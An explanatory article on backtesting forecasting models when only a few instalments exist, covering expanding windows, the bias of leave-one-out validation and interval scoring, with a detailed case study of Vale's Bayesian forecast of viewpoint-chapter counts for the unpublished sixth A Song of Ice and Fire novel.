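# Testing a forecasting model on earlier instalments when only a few exist

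## What does it mean to fit a model to the past and predict the next instalment?

To backtest a forecasting model, a forecaster fits it to the data up to some point in the past, uses it to predict what came next, and scores the prediction against the known outcome. Economists and engineers usually do this with hundreds or thousands of observations. The test is harder to run, and its results are much harder to interpret, when there are only a handful, such as the five published novels of an unfinished series, six earthquakes on one stretch of a fault, or a dozen elections under the same rules. An instalment is one item in such a sequence. It arrives as a unit and has a fixed place in the order.

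Forecasters use backtests because the alternative is to wait for the next instalment. A sunspot cycle lasts about eleven years, and a novelist can take as long to write a book. Until then, the earlier instalments are the main evidence of whether to trust a model's forecast.

A close match between a model and the earlier instalments is weak evidence that the model will predict the next one. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, traces this point back to Larson, who noted in 1931 that an error computed on the data used to fit a model is likely to understate the model's error on new data. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its height and its slope, so it can pass exactly through any two instalments. A suitable curve with five adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any five. It would fit five random values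 just as well, so the perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict the sixth.

### The expanding window

A backtest gets round this by hiding the outcome from the fit. The hiding starts at the forecast origin, which Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, define as the last known data point from which the forecasting begins. Ideally the model produces a predictive distribution there, meaning a probability for every possible value of the next outcome, because a single best guess leaves out how sure the model is. (How to score a distribution is a question of its own.)

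The model also needs to be compared with a baseline, a simple forecast that it has to beat before anyone credits it with skill. The simplest baseline in common use repeats the last known value, and it is harder to beat than it looks. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that if each value equals the previous one plus random noise with a mean of zero, repeating the last value is the best forecast in theory, and any method that appears to do better has been lucky. They add that a sufficiently large dataset should show that the advantage was luck, but five instalments are too few for that.

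A forecaster could pick one origin, make one prediction and stop. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, gives the reason for not doing so: a series may contain an outlier or a sudden shift in level, and a poor model may beat a better one at that single origin only because of it. The usual remedy is to move the origin forward and test again. When the forecaster keeps all the earlier data at each move, the procedure is an expanding window:

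1. Choose L, the smallest number of instalments that will do for a first fit.
2. Fit the model to instalments 1 to L and to nothing later.
3. Write down the model's prediction for instalment L+1.
4. Score that prediction against what happened.
5. Add instalment L+1 to the data, refit, predict instalment L+2, and go on until the last known instalment has had its turn.
6. Put the baseline through the same steps and compare the totals.

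With N known instalments, written y₁ to y_N, the total is

$$\text{Total score}=\sum_{i=L}^{N-1} S\big(\text{prediction of } y_{i+1}\text{ from } y_1,\dots,y_i,\;\; y_{i+1}\big)$$

where S is whatever scoring rule the forecaster has chosen. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, use the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the actual outcome, and they call the whole family of such tests leave-future-out cross-validation. The sum has N−L terms. Five instalments with L=2 therefore give three scores: the third instalment predicted from the first two, the fourth from the first three, and the fifth from the first four.

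Forecasting further ahead leaves fewer scores to judge a model by. With N instalments, L of them used for the first fit, a test of forecasts M steps ahead gives N−L−M+1 scores. *Interpretable models for forecasting high-dimensional functional time series* (2026) uses Japanese mortality data for the 49 years from 1975 to 2023, with the first 39 years used for the first fit. That leaves ten forecasts one year ahead, nine forecasts two years ahead, and a single forecast ten years ahead. With five novels and L=2, a test of forecasts for the book after next gives two scores.

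To illustrate the procedure, suppose five instalments have the values 10, 12, 15, 15 and 19. The model is a straight line, refitted by least squares at each origin, and the baseline repeats the last value. For simplicity, the score is the absolute error of a single best guess, so lower is better.

| Instalments used | Line predicts | Baseline predicts | Outcome | Line's error | Baseline's error |
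|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 14.0 | 12 | 15 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 1–3 | 17.3 | 15 | 15 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 1–4 | 17.5 | 15 | 19 | 1.5 | 4 |

The line's average prediction error is 1.61 and the baseline's is 2.33, though the baseline is closer in one of the three rounds. A line fitted to all five values misses them by only 0.56 on average, about a third of the line's average prediction error.

The forecast for the sixth instalment comes from a fit to all five values, which is not one of the three fits in the table. Nobody can score that forecast until the sixth instalment arrives. The backtest measures how well the forecasting method did on earlier instalments, and the forecaster has to assume that the result also holds for the sixth.

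### How many instalments to hold back for the first fit

A small L gives more scores, but the early ones come from a model fitted to very little data. Raising L gives the model more data but leaves fewer tests of it. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that no scheme can avoid this trade-off if every fit uses only the past. The smallest share of the data used in any fit, plus the share tested, cannot exceed 1.

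The smallest fitting share and the tested share can add up to at most 1. If the earliest tested item is at position p among N, the fit that predicts it can use at most the p−1 items before it, so the smallest fitting share is at most (p−1)/N. All the tested items are at position p or later, so the tested share is at most (N−p+1)/N. These two bounds sum to 1. The expanding window reaches this limit, which leaves only L to choose. With five instalments and L=2, the shares are 2/5 and 3/5.

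Li also works out the drawback of each choice. Fitting to little data gives an average score that makes the final model look worse than it is, provided that more data improves the model and that the process behind the series is not changing. In the example above, the average fit used three instalments, while the real forecast will use five. Complicated models tend to need more data before they perform well, so a comparison based on short fits favours simple ones. Testing few items makes the average score noisy, because its variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of items tested.

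With five instalments, noise can decide the result. In the invented example, the line's lead over the baseline depends on L, even though the data and both methods stay the same. The lead is 0.72 with L=2. Raising L to 3 drops the first row of the table and shrinks the lead to 0.08. With L=4, only the last row remains and the lead jumps to 2.5. A forecaster therefore has to choose L before seeing the scores, because trying several values and reporting the one with the best result is not really a test.

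There is no general rule for the minimum number of observations to use for fitting. Bürkner and colleagues say that it depends on the application and on how informative the data are. They use 25 out of 200 in their simulations, 20 out of 98 for the water level of Lake Huron, and 100 out of more than 800 for a record of cherry blossom dates. Researchers who work with rare events have to accept fewer. *SeFEF* (2025), a framework for evaluating forecasts of epileptic seizures, has default minimums of three seizures for fitting and three for each test. That requires six events, one more than a series of five novels provides.

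The number of adjustable quantities in a model sets a rough minimum for how many instalments it must be fitted to before it can predict the next. A straight line needs two, and with exactly two there are no misses from which to estimate how wide the prediction should be. A third allows a first, very rough estimate of the spread. Bayesian models are an exception because they start from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the forecaster believed before seeing the data. They can make a prediction with L=0, in which case the first instalment tests the prior alone. Bürkner and colleagues note that the log scores then add up to the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, a standard Bayesian measure of how probable the model made the whole sequence in advance. Five instalments then give five scores, though the earliest mostly test the prior, which is reasonable if the prior is part of what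 the forecaster wants to test.

### Why leaving out one instalment flatters the model

Leave-one-out cross-validation gives more than three scores by ignoring the order of the instalments. It removes one instalment, fits the model to all the others, predicts the missing one, and repeats this for each instalment in turn. Five instalments give five scores, each from a fit to four. The fitting share is 4/5 and the tested share is 1, well past the limit for tests that respect time.

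Li shows that the two shares can sum to more than 1 only by as much as some fit draws on data from after the item it predicts. Here the excess is 4/5, and the fit that predicts the first instalment takes all four of its data points from later instalments. A forecast of the sixth instalment will have no later data to use. Leave-one-out mostly tests how well the model fills a gap between known instalments, whereas a forecast has to go beyond the last one.

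In the invented example, the straight line has an average leave-one-out error of 0.90, against 1.61 in the expanding window. Part of the difference arises because leave-one-out also scores the first two instalments, which happen to lie close to the line. On the last three instalments, the averages are 1.45 and 1.61. For the fifth instalment, both methods give an error of 1.5 because both fit the line to the first four instalments and predict the fifth.

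Bürkner and colleagues measured the optimism on longer series. They simulated six kinds of process, some with a straight or curved trend, some with values that depended on the two before, and some with both, running 100 trials of 200 observations under each condition. Leave-one-out overstated the accuracy of forecasts one step ahead for every process except the constant one, and did so most for series with a trend. They also tested a model that predicts the level of Lake Huron each year from the previous four, using data from 1875 to 1972. The log scores of the forecasts summed to −93.5, while leave-one-out gave −88.9 (higher is better). Over the 78 predicted years, leave-one-out therefore overstated the probability density the model gave each outcome by about 6 per cent on average. For the cherry blossom dates, the corresponding totals were −2345.7 and −2340.3 over 727 predictions, an average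 overstatement of less than 1 per cent.

Those gaps are small, but in both records even the first prediction rested on at least 20 past values, so the model lost little when later values were withheld. In a sequence of five, withholding later instalments when predicting the third cuts the data from four items to two. The optimism may well be larger in such a short sequence, particularly one with a trend, though we can't estimate how much larger from the lake and blossom records.

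Most of the paper by Bürkner and colleagues is about a shortcut that avoids refitting a slow model at every origin. With five instalments, the exact calculation takes only three fits, so the shortcut is unnecessary.

### When ordinary cross-validation is defensible

Some statisticians do not insist on keeping data in time order when testing a model. *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) defends ordinary K-fold cross-validation for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. K-fold splits the data into K groups and predicts each group from all the others. A purely autoregressive model predicts each value from a fixed number of values just before it in the same series, so the data can be arranged as a table in which each row holds a few past values and the value that followed them. If those past values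 capture all the useful information in the series' history, only unrelated noise is left in each row, and the order of the rows matters much less. Bergmeir and colleagues found that K-fold compared well with tests on held-out later data, which is consistent with its main advantage, that it uses every observation for both fitting and testing. The argument also assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time.

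Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, disputes part of this. The noise in one value affects the values after it, so a model fitted to those later values is influenced by the noise in the value it is supposed to predict. This biases the cross-validation even when the errors are unpredictable. Lusompa shows that the bias fades as the series grows and is absent when the item to predict is the last one. Neither result helps cross-validation on a short sequence, because the first requires a long series and the second case is just an ordinary forecast.

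*CVar*, by Caceres and Hyndman, documents a function in the statistical language R that runs this kind of cross-validation and checks whether the model's errors are correlated. If they are, according to Quantargo's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, a guide to the same function, the cross-validated errors can be too low and the forecaster should not use them. By default, the check covers errors up to 24 steps apart. A model that predicts each instalment from the one before produces only four errors for a sequence of five, and these are at most three steps apart. A forecaster with five instalments therefore cannot meaningfully check that the errors are uncorrelated, as the method requires.

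### What the large comparisons found

Experiments can partly settle which method best estimates a model's error. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared eleven methods, four of them forms of cross-validation and seven that always test on later data. They used 62 real series, including water consumption, share prices, air quality and river flow, and 1,000 simulated series of 200 values from each of three stationary processes. They set aside the last 30 per cent of every real series and ran each method on the first 70 per cent. Then they refitted the model to the whole first part, measured its actual error on the part set aside, and ranked the methods by how close their estimates were to that error.

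The results on the synthetic series agreed with the earlier finding by Bergmeir's group that cross-validation generally estimates the error better than a single test on the last block of data. The ranking of the other methods changed from one process to the next. Expanding and sliding windows that moved forward in blocks ranked best on one process and worst on another.

On the real series, however, tests on later data did best, and a method that repeats the test at randomly chosen origins ranked first. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the true error, while methods that preserve time order tended to overestimate it. Ordinary cross-validation had the best average rank on the 31 stationary series but was among the worst methods on the other 31.

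Schnaubelt attributes this pattern to two sources of error in testing. The process may change between the fitting data and the data to come, and the test may fit the model to less data than the final version will have. Testing on later data reduces the first error but increases the second. In his simulations where the links between successive values slowly weakened, tests on later data gave better estimates for long series, but cross-validation did better for series below about 2,000 values.

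That result seems to count against using the expanding window for very short sequences, but it does not settle the matter, because the shortest series in that experiment had 250 values. Cerqueira and colleagues varied the length of their synthetic series from 100 to 3,000 values and saw no noticeable effect on the accuracy of the estimates. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and neither experiment tested series with anywhere near as few as five values.

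Nearly all of this literature likewise deals with series much longer than a few instalments. The simulations by Bergmeir's group and Bürkner's group both used series of 200 values, and the real series in the 62-series comparison had between 949 and 3,000 values. The winning method in that comparison fits the model to 60 per cent of a series and tests it on the next 10 per cent, which for five novels means fitting to three books and predicting half of one. The rankings therefore do not carry over to short sequences, and neither do customary settings such as ten folds.

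The count of N−L scores and Li's limit carry over, because they depend only on the order of the items and so hold for a sequence of any length. Leave-one-out also errs in the same direction, though not necessarily by the same amount, because a model fitted to later instalments uses information that no forecaster will have. That information helps most when the sequence has a trend. Many sequences that people want to extend have a trend, or have changed along the way as an author slowed down or an electorate shifted.

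Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, report that in most forecasting settings researchers still widely believe a credible test must keep the data in time order. Their alternative trains a model on some series and tests it on the later part of others, so it needs a large collection of series. For a single sequence of five, the expanding window remains the sensible default because it tests the model on the forecaster's task, predicting the next instalment from the earlier ones. No experiment has shown that it estimates error most accurately at that length, and with three scores to average, no method could be very accurate.

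## How did the test work on a series of five novels?

George R. R. Martin published five novels of *A Song of Ice and Fire*, the fantasy series adapted for television as *Game of Thrones*, between 1996 and 2011, and readers expect two more. Martin tells each chapter from one character's point of view. In *Bayesian Prediction for The Winds of Winter*, Vale (2014) used the number of chapters each character has in each book to forecast the sixth novel. Vale also tested the method on the earlier books and published a list of the method's flaws.

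Vale asked what someone could predict from only a table of 24 characters by five books, compiled by fans at a French website. The forecast uses no information about the plot. The extract below has a row for each character who narrates a chapter in the first three books, not counting prologues and epilogues, and one row of totals for the other twelve.

| Character | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Book 4 | Book 5 | All five |
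|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddard | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Catelyn | 11 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Sansa | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 24 |
| Arya | 5 | 10 | 13 | 3 | 2 | 33 |
| Bran | 7 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 21 |
| Jon Snow | 9 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 13 | 42 |
| Daenerys | 10 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 31 |
| Tyrion | 9 | 15 | 11 | 0 | 12 | 47 |
| Theon | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Davos | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Samwell | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
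| Jaime | 0 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 17 |
| Twelve others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 19 | 46 |
| Total | 72 | 69 | 80 | 45 | 71 | 337 |

An expanding window that starts with two books tests the model on books 3, 4 and 5, and each test produces one outcome per character. Those outcomes provide more evidence than a single number would, but less than the same number of independent outcomes, because the counts within one book depend on each other.

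### The model

Vale assumed that each character is on stage for one unbroken stretch of the series and off stage before and after it. Off stage, the character narrates no chapters. On stage, the number of chapters in each book follows a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts, which has a single adjustable number: its average, written λ. In symbols, if $X_{it}$ is the number of chapters that character *i* narrates in book *t*, then

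$$X_{it}\sim\begin{cases}\text{Poisson}(\lambda_i) & \text{if } |t-\beta_i|<\tau_i\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where β is the middle of the character's stretch on stage and τ is half its length. A character with β = 4 and τ = 2 is on stage in books 3, 4 and 5. If that character's λ is 3.7, the Poisson formula gives between one and seven chapters in about 94 per cent of the books in that stretch, and none at all in about 2 per cent.

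Three numbers per character make 72 for the full table, which has only 120 entries. The backtest on book 3 would have been hopeless that way, since it would have meant estimating 27 numbers for nine characters from the 18 counts in the first two books. Vale therefore used a hierarchical model. Each character still has a λ, a β and a τ, but the model draws these from distributions that all the characters share, and it estimates those distributions too. There is one normal distribution each for β, τ and the logarithm of λ, and each has a mean and a spread, which makes six shared parameters.

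The method relies on characters in the same series having something in common, such as how long a typical one lasts. Melisandre has narrated only one chapter in five books, so the shared distributions base her forecast mostly on the other 23 characters. Vale, in the statistics magazine Significance, called this a standard technique for data that follow several units over time, and said there was too little data for anything more complicated than a Poisson distribution.

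In one fit to all five books, the shared distributions centred on a λ of about 3.7, a β of 4 and a τ of 2. Vale restricted β and τ to between 0 and 7. Without a limit, a character with β and τ both equal to 3 would be indistinguishable in the data from one with both equal to 3,000, because each would be on stage in all five published books.

A Bayesian fit also needs a prior for the six shared parameters. Vale made it extremely vague, with a standard deviation of 1,000 for each of the three means. The fitting program then ran for 101,000 rounds. Vale discarded the first 1,000 and kept every hundredth of the rest, which left 1,000 simulated versions of book 6. The forecast for a character is the distribution of that character's chapter counts across these versions.

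Two statisticians objected to the vague prior within weeks. Christian Robert, blogging as Xi'an (2014), in *The winds of Winter [Bayesian prediction]*, called such priors "terrible". Baio (2014), in *Bayes of thrones*, thought them a missed opportunity, because people have strong expert knowledge of this subject to put in. A reader of the books knows who is dead. Vale replied in *Significance* that informative priors could have captured some details of the story, but that others seemed very difficult to include.

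The objection matters for the backtest as well as the forecast. A prior this vague puts nearly all its weight on averages that are either close to zero or extremely large. The model can't make useful predictions until it has been fitted to some of the books, so the forecaster loses some of the few available tests.

### What two books could say about the third

Vale fitted the model to books 1 and 2 and compared its predictions for book 3 with the real counts. The comparison used 50 and 80 per cent prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the outcome with the stated probability. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. With nine characters, about seven outcomes should fall inside the 80 per cent intervals and four or five inside the 50 per cent ones.

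Vale judged the coverage satisfactory but the intervals "much too wide to be of interest". The paper plots the intervals against the outcomes without scoring them, so both judgements are based on looking at the chart.

The width is not surprising given how little evidence the model had. Predicting whether a character will still be around in book 3 requires an estimate of how long characters last, and the only evidence on that is when they arrive and leave. In the nine rows that Vale used, one character leaves after book 1 (Eddard) and one arrives in book 2 (Theon). The other seven narrate chapters in both books, which is consistent with either a short stay or a long one.

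Uncertainty about who will leave strongly affects the intervals. An 80 per cent interval of the usual kind cuts off the lowest and highest tenths of the distribution, so its lower end is zero whenever the chance of no chapters is 10 per cent or more. This happens for all 24 characters in the forecast for book 6, even though that forecast draws on all five novels. Cersei is the least likely to be absent, with a 10.5 per cent chance of no chapters, and her interval runs from 0 to 9. A single interval also hides the shape of the forecast for some characters. Vale summed up Sansa's forecast as either no chapters or three to seven.

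The test has a small error. The paper gives the number of characters in books 1 and 2 as nine, but its table has ten. Vale fitted the model to the first nine rows, which left out the tenth character, Davos, who narrates three chapters in book 2 and six in book 3. Leaving him out probably changed the intervals only slightly, but it removed one of the only two arrivals in the data.

The test also leaves out characters who first narrate a chapter in book 3. The model has no row for anyone who has not narrated before, so it makes no prediction to score. Jaime has nine chapters in that book and Samwell has five, or 14 of its 80, so even perfect predictions for the ten existing narrators would have missed more than a sixth of the book.

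A forecaster also could not have run quite this test before book 3 came out. Vale chose the model in 2014, knowing how the series had continued, including that characters come and go and that readers expected seven books. Statisticians call it leakage when information that nobody had at the forecast origin enters a backtest, whether through the data or the choice of model. It is impossible to say how much leakage helped here, and the intervals came out too wide anyway.

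### Repeating the previous book

Vale did not compare the model with a simpler forecast. On *Bayes of Thrones*, a question-and-answer page about the project, Vale has an imaginary sceptic reduce the model to the rule that a character will have about as many chapters as in the last book, unless dead. Vale replies that a model also gives a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't show whether the model's best guesses are any better than the simple rule's.

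The simple rule is easy to test from the table. For book 3, it predicts each character's count in book 2. The errors for the ten characters, in the order of the table, are 0, 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 1, 4, 6 and 3 chapters. They add up to 25, an average of 2.5 chapters per character. The ten characters narrate an average of 6.6 chapters each in book 3, so the rule does fairly well. Its largest miss is Theon, who goes from six chapters to none and then returns in book 5. (Without Davos, the average error is 2.4.)

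For book 4, the same rule does much worse. The errors for the twelve characters in the first three books add up to 62 chapters, or about 5.2 per character. The rule predicts 80 chapters for these characters, and they get 18.

The table below adds the corresponding figures for book 5 and compares the rule with a baseline forecast of zero chapters for every character. The last row treats books 4 and 5 as a single volume.

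| Book predicted | Characters scored | Average error, repeating the previous book | Average error, predicting zero for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book 3 | 10 | 2.50 | 6.60 |
| Book 4 | 12 | 5.17 | 1.50 |
| Book 5 | 20 | 4.35 | 3.00 |
| Books 4 and 5 combined | 12 | 3.00 | 5.83 |

The silly forecast does much worse than repeating the last book on book 3, but better on books 4 and 5. Averaging the three tests by book would therefore suggest that predicting nothing at all (average error 3.7) is better than repeating the last book (4.0). The last row suggests that this happened because the two volumes were counted separately. When they count as one, repeating the previous book works nearly as well as it did for book 3.

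### The book that Martin divided

Books 4 and 5 began as one novel, which grew too long to publish in one volume. Martin and his publishers considered printing it as Part One and Part Two, but he told the magazine Locus in 2005 that he disliked this because the first part would have given no resolution to any of its 18 viewpoint characters. He divided the story by character instead. Martin wrote in his blog post *Talking About the Dance* (2011) that he made the split in June 2005 and took the chapters about Tyrion and Daenerys out of book 4. They and Jon Snow returned in book 5, where the three have 35 of the 71 chapters in Vale's table.

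Eddard has zero chapters because he is dead, whereas Jon Snow, Daenerys and Tyrion have zero in book 4 because Martin put their chapters in the next volume. The simple rule missed by 62 chapters on book 4. These three characters account for 39 of them, together with Bran and Davos, who also disappear from book 4 and come back in book 5.

Vale's model can't easily produce such a gap, because it gives each character a single unbroken stretch on stage. If Jon Snow is on stage throughout, he averages 8.4 chapters per book over the five books, and a Poisson distribution with that average gives him zero chapters in about one book in 4,400.

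Vale fitted the model to the first three books and found the output more interesting than in the first test, but could not tell how to evaluate it because of the split. A forecast of several Jon Snow chapters in book 4 would have been wrong about the published volume but roughly right about the story Martin was writing, and it isn't clear which of these the model should be judged against. Even a perfect forecast for the existing narrators would have covered only 40 per cent of book 4, since first-time narrators have 27 of its 45 chapters.

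For the forecast of book 6, Vale dealt with the split by smoothing the data. The method adds up each character's chapters in books 4 and 5 and shares the sum between the two in proportion to their lengths:

$$M'_{i4}=\frac{c_4}{c_4+c_5}\,(M_{i4}+M_{i5}),\qquad M'_{i5}=\frac{c_5}{c_4+c_5}\,(M_{i4}+M_{i5})$$

Here $M_{i4}$ and $M_{i5}$ are character *i*'s real counts, and $c_4$ and $c_5$ are the numbers of chapters in the two books (45 and 71 in the table). Jon Snow's counts of 0 and 13 become about 5.0 and 8.0, and Brienne's counts of 8 and 0 become about 3.1 and 4.9.

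This smoothing is reasonable for forecasting book 6, since both volumes were available by then, but it rules out a clean test on book 5 because the smoothed figures for book 4 include data from book 5. Jon Snow's smoothed figure of 5.0 chapters for book 4 comes entirely from book 5. Melisandre, who first narrates a chapter in book 5, is given 0.4 of a chapter in book 4. Every character's smoothed figure for book 5 is exactly 71/45 (about 1.58) times the figure for book 4, so a forecaster could predict the smoothed book 5 figures perfectly by multiplying the book 4 figures by that ratio.

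Testing on book 5 with the original counts avoids that leakage, but Vale found that when a character's latest count is zero, the model nearly always predicts zero for the next book. Fitted to the original counts for books 1 to 4, it would therefore almost certainly have predicted zero for Jon Snow, Daenerys and Tyrion, who together take up half of book 5. Vale reports no test on book 5.

The remaining option is to treat books 4 and 5 as one book. Vale thought the model would probably fit the resulting table better, but was reluctant to lose one of only five columns. Combining the books would also have cut the number of tests from three to two. The combined book would have 116 chapters, while the first three have 69 to 80 each, so its counts would not be strictly comparable with theirs either.

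The boundary between books 5 and 6 is no firmer. Martin wrote in the 2011 post that he and his editors had moved some finished chapters from book 5 into book 6. He named five characters with no chapters in book 5 (Sansa, Samwell, Aeron, Arianne and Brienne) and said that several of them already had finished chapters for book 6. Anyone who read the post, which was public three years before Vale made the forecast, would have known that at least some of those zeros came from editing. The model, however, gave Aeron a 42 per cent chance of having no chapters in book 6 and Arianne a 36 per cent chance. Baio wanted the prior to include this sort of knowledge.

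### The check on simulated books

Vale also tested the model on invented data. The purpose was to find mistakes in the program, and the method was to generate data from known parameters and see whether the fit recovers them:

1. Choose values for the six shared parameters, close to those estimated from the real books.
2. Use the model to generate an artificial table of chapter counts.
3. Fit the model to that table and calculate intervals for the six parameters.
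4. Check whether the intervals contain the values chosen in the first step.
5. Repeat for 100 tables, which gives 600 intervals at each level of probability.

The intervals for the parameters had roughly the right coverage. Vale also checked the intervals for predictions of the next book, and their coverage was too high. This happened because chapters come in whole numbers, so an interval usually has to include more than its stated probability. For example, Melisandre's 50 per cent interval for book 6 runs from zero chapters to one, and 76 per cent of the simulated books fall inside it.

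This makes the result for book 3 less reassuring. When the counts are small, intervals like these will contain a larger share of outcomes than their stated percentage, even if the model is exactly right, so "satisfactory" coverage is easier to achieve than it sounds.

The check is good evidence that the program does what Vale intended, at least for parameters like those in the real fit, since the artificial tables came from values very close to those estimates. But it can't show whether Martin's characters behave as the model assumes, because the artificial tables were generated to satisfy every assumption. For example, an artificial series never includes a book that its author divided by character, as Martin's does.

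One variation of the test exposed a weakness. The model can generate characters with no chapters in any book, but the real table cannot contain them because the fans listed only characters who had narrated at least one chapter. When Vale deleted these all-zero rows from the artificial tables before fitting, coverage of the parameter intervals fell by about ten percentage points, so an 80 per cent interval contained the true value only about 70 per cent of the time. Vale saw no obvious way to avoid this bias.

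### The flaws that Vale lists

The paper's list of flaws begins with the bias from missing rows and also includes the Poisson distribution, which Vale chose mainly because it has the fewest parameters. This distribution requires the variance of a character's counts to equal their average. Arya's five counts average 6.6 but have a variance of 22.3, more than three times what the assumption allows, though part of that variance comes from the division of books 4 and 5. Without book 4, Tyrion's counts vary less than Poisson counts would. Vale mentions the negative binomial, a more flexible distribution for counts, but rejects it as too complicated for so little data.

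The shortage of data also undermines the reason for using a hierarchical model. The shared distributions are supposed to pull estimates for unusual characters towards the typical one, so that one odd count does not dominate a forecast. Vale concluded that 24 characters were too few for this to work properly, and that the individual estimates roughly followed the pattern in each character's own row. This is why the model treated anyone whose latest count was zero as finished, and it was one reason for smoothing the data.

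Vale also points out that the model treats characters as independent once their parameters are known, whereas in a real book more chapters for one character mean fewer for the others. As a result, the model doesn't constrain the total number of chapters to be near the usual 70 or so. Vale didn't correct this because doing so would have over-complicated the model.

Every book since the first has introduced new characters, and those introduced in books 2 to 5 had 9, 14, 27 and 11 chapters respectively. Vale made a rough estimate for book 6 by subtraction. The existing characters together average 59.3 chapters in the simulated versions, and a typical book has about 70, which leaves about 11 for new characters. Xi'an thought this was high for a series that should end in two more books.

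The forecast ignores the plot, so some of its predictions look absurd to a reader. Quentyn dies in book 5, yet the model gives him a 73.5 per cent chance of narrating at least one chapter in book 6. His four chapters across books 4 and 5 give him the same smoothed row as Asha, Victarion and Barristan, and therefore the same forecast. The model also gives Jon Snow, who is apparently dying at the end of book 5, a 62 per cent chance of at least one chapter, though Vale admitted in Significance to expecting the opposite.

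### Still waiting for book 6

Vale hoped to review the forecast once the sixth novel appeared. More than twelve years after Vale made the forecast, the novel has not appeared, so nobody can score the forecast yet. Stone's *Winds Of Winter* (2025), updated on 30 November 2026, and Begeek's *The Winds of Winter* (2026), published two days later, both report that George R.R. Martin has still not finished the book. The list of novels on the *Winds of Winter* page of Martin's website stops at book 5.

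Begeek also reports that Martin's publishers suggested splitting the sixth book in two and that he refused. Had he agreed, it would have been unclear which volume the forecast was about, the same problem the backtest had.

Only partial evidence is available. Vale noted in 2014 that Martin had reportedly released preview chapters for Arya, Arianne, Victarion and Barristan. In his blog post *A Winter Garden*, Martin (2022) said that Victarion, Arianne, Jon Connington, Areo and Aeron would all have chapters. The model gave those five 75, 64, 62, 59 and 58 per cent chances, respectively, of having at least one chapter. The baseline, which repeated the counts from book 5, would have given Arianne and Aeron none, so the model did better on those two.

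But the evidence is one-sided, because previews and announcements can confirm that a character will appear but rarely confirm that one won't. If the five chances were independent, the model's probability of all five appearing would be only about 10 per cent. That doesn't count against the model, because Martin picked the five names from among the characters he was writing about. A fair test also needs the characters who don't appear, and they can't be known until the book is finished. As of Begeek's report, Martin had not confirmed Jon Snow as a viewpoint character.

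In the 2022 post, Martin also promised that there would be no new viewpoint characters, whereas Vale estimated that newcomers would have about 11 chapters. If Martin keeps this promise and the book has the usual 70 or so chapters, the forecast for the existing characters is about 11 chapters too low in total. But he may not keep it. By his own account, he once said that he meant to introduce only one new viewpoint character in book 5, and he ended up with four.

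Vale proposes to judge the model by all its predictions together once the book comes out. In HuffPost's *Can Statistics Predict Game of Thrones, and Why Does It Matter?* (2014), Vale compares this to how a gambler judges a racing system. The gambler would put one losing bet at even odds down to bad luck, but would suspect that the odds were wrong after a long run of losses. Vale answers "Probably not" to the question of whether the forecast will work, and the article calls the choice of model "quite arbitrary".

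## How should a prediction with a wide interval be judged?

Vale found the coverage for book 3 satisfactory but the intervals too wide to be useful. Both can be true, because anyone can make an interval contain the true value by widening it enough. "Between 0 and 80 chapters" has been right for every character in all five books, but readers learn nothing from it. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster who always answers with the interval from minus infinity to plus infinity and so has perfect coverage.

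### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if outcomes agree with the stated probabilities, so that 80 per cent intervals contain about 80 per cent of outcomes in the long run. Sharpness is how narrow the forecasts are, which anyone can measure before the outcomes are known. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes that forecasters seek the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. Calibration comes first because, as *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) puts it, a very precise forecast is not useful if it is clearly wrong.

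Gneiting and colleagues use a simulation to show why calibration is not enough. At each of 10,000 steps, a computer drew a number from a bell curve centred on zero, then drew the outcome from a second bell curve centred on that number. One forecaster knew the first number each time, while another issued the same forecast at every step, based on the long-run spread of outcomes. Their 90 per cent intervals contained 90.0 and 90.7 per cent of the outcomes respectively, so coverage did not distinguish them. But the informed forecaster's intervals were 3.29 wide and the other's were 4.65.

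With only a few outcomes, coverage is also hard to measure. Vale's test on book 3 had nine 80 per cent intervals. The table shows how often nine such intervals would give various results if each succeeded or failed independently.

| True coverage of the intervals | Exactly 7 of 9 succeed | At least 8 succeed | All 9 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16% | 7% | 1% |
| 80% (calibrated) | 30% | 44% | 13% |
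| 95% (too wide) | 6% | 93% | 63% |

A calibrated model's 80 per cent intervals would often contain the actual counts for eight or more of the nine characters, and this result is only about twice as likely if the intervals are much too wide. Seven out of nine, the closest possible result to 80 per cent, would also occur fairly often with intervals that cover only 60 per cent. Because the counts within one book are not independent, nine characters provide even less evidence than nine independent counts would.

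### The interval score

A single score needs to combine narrowness and coverage, because a forecaster who pursues them separately can achieve both on average and still forecast badly. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) simulated a series whose variability changed from step to step and made 100,000 forecasts with each of three kinds of 95 per cent interval. All three had almost exactly the right coverage. The kind with the smallest average width was narrow partly because it shrank to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain.

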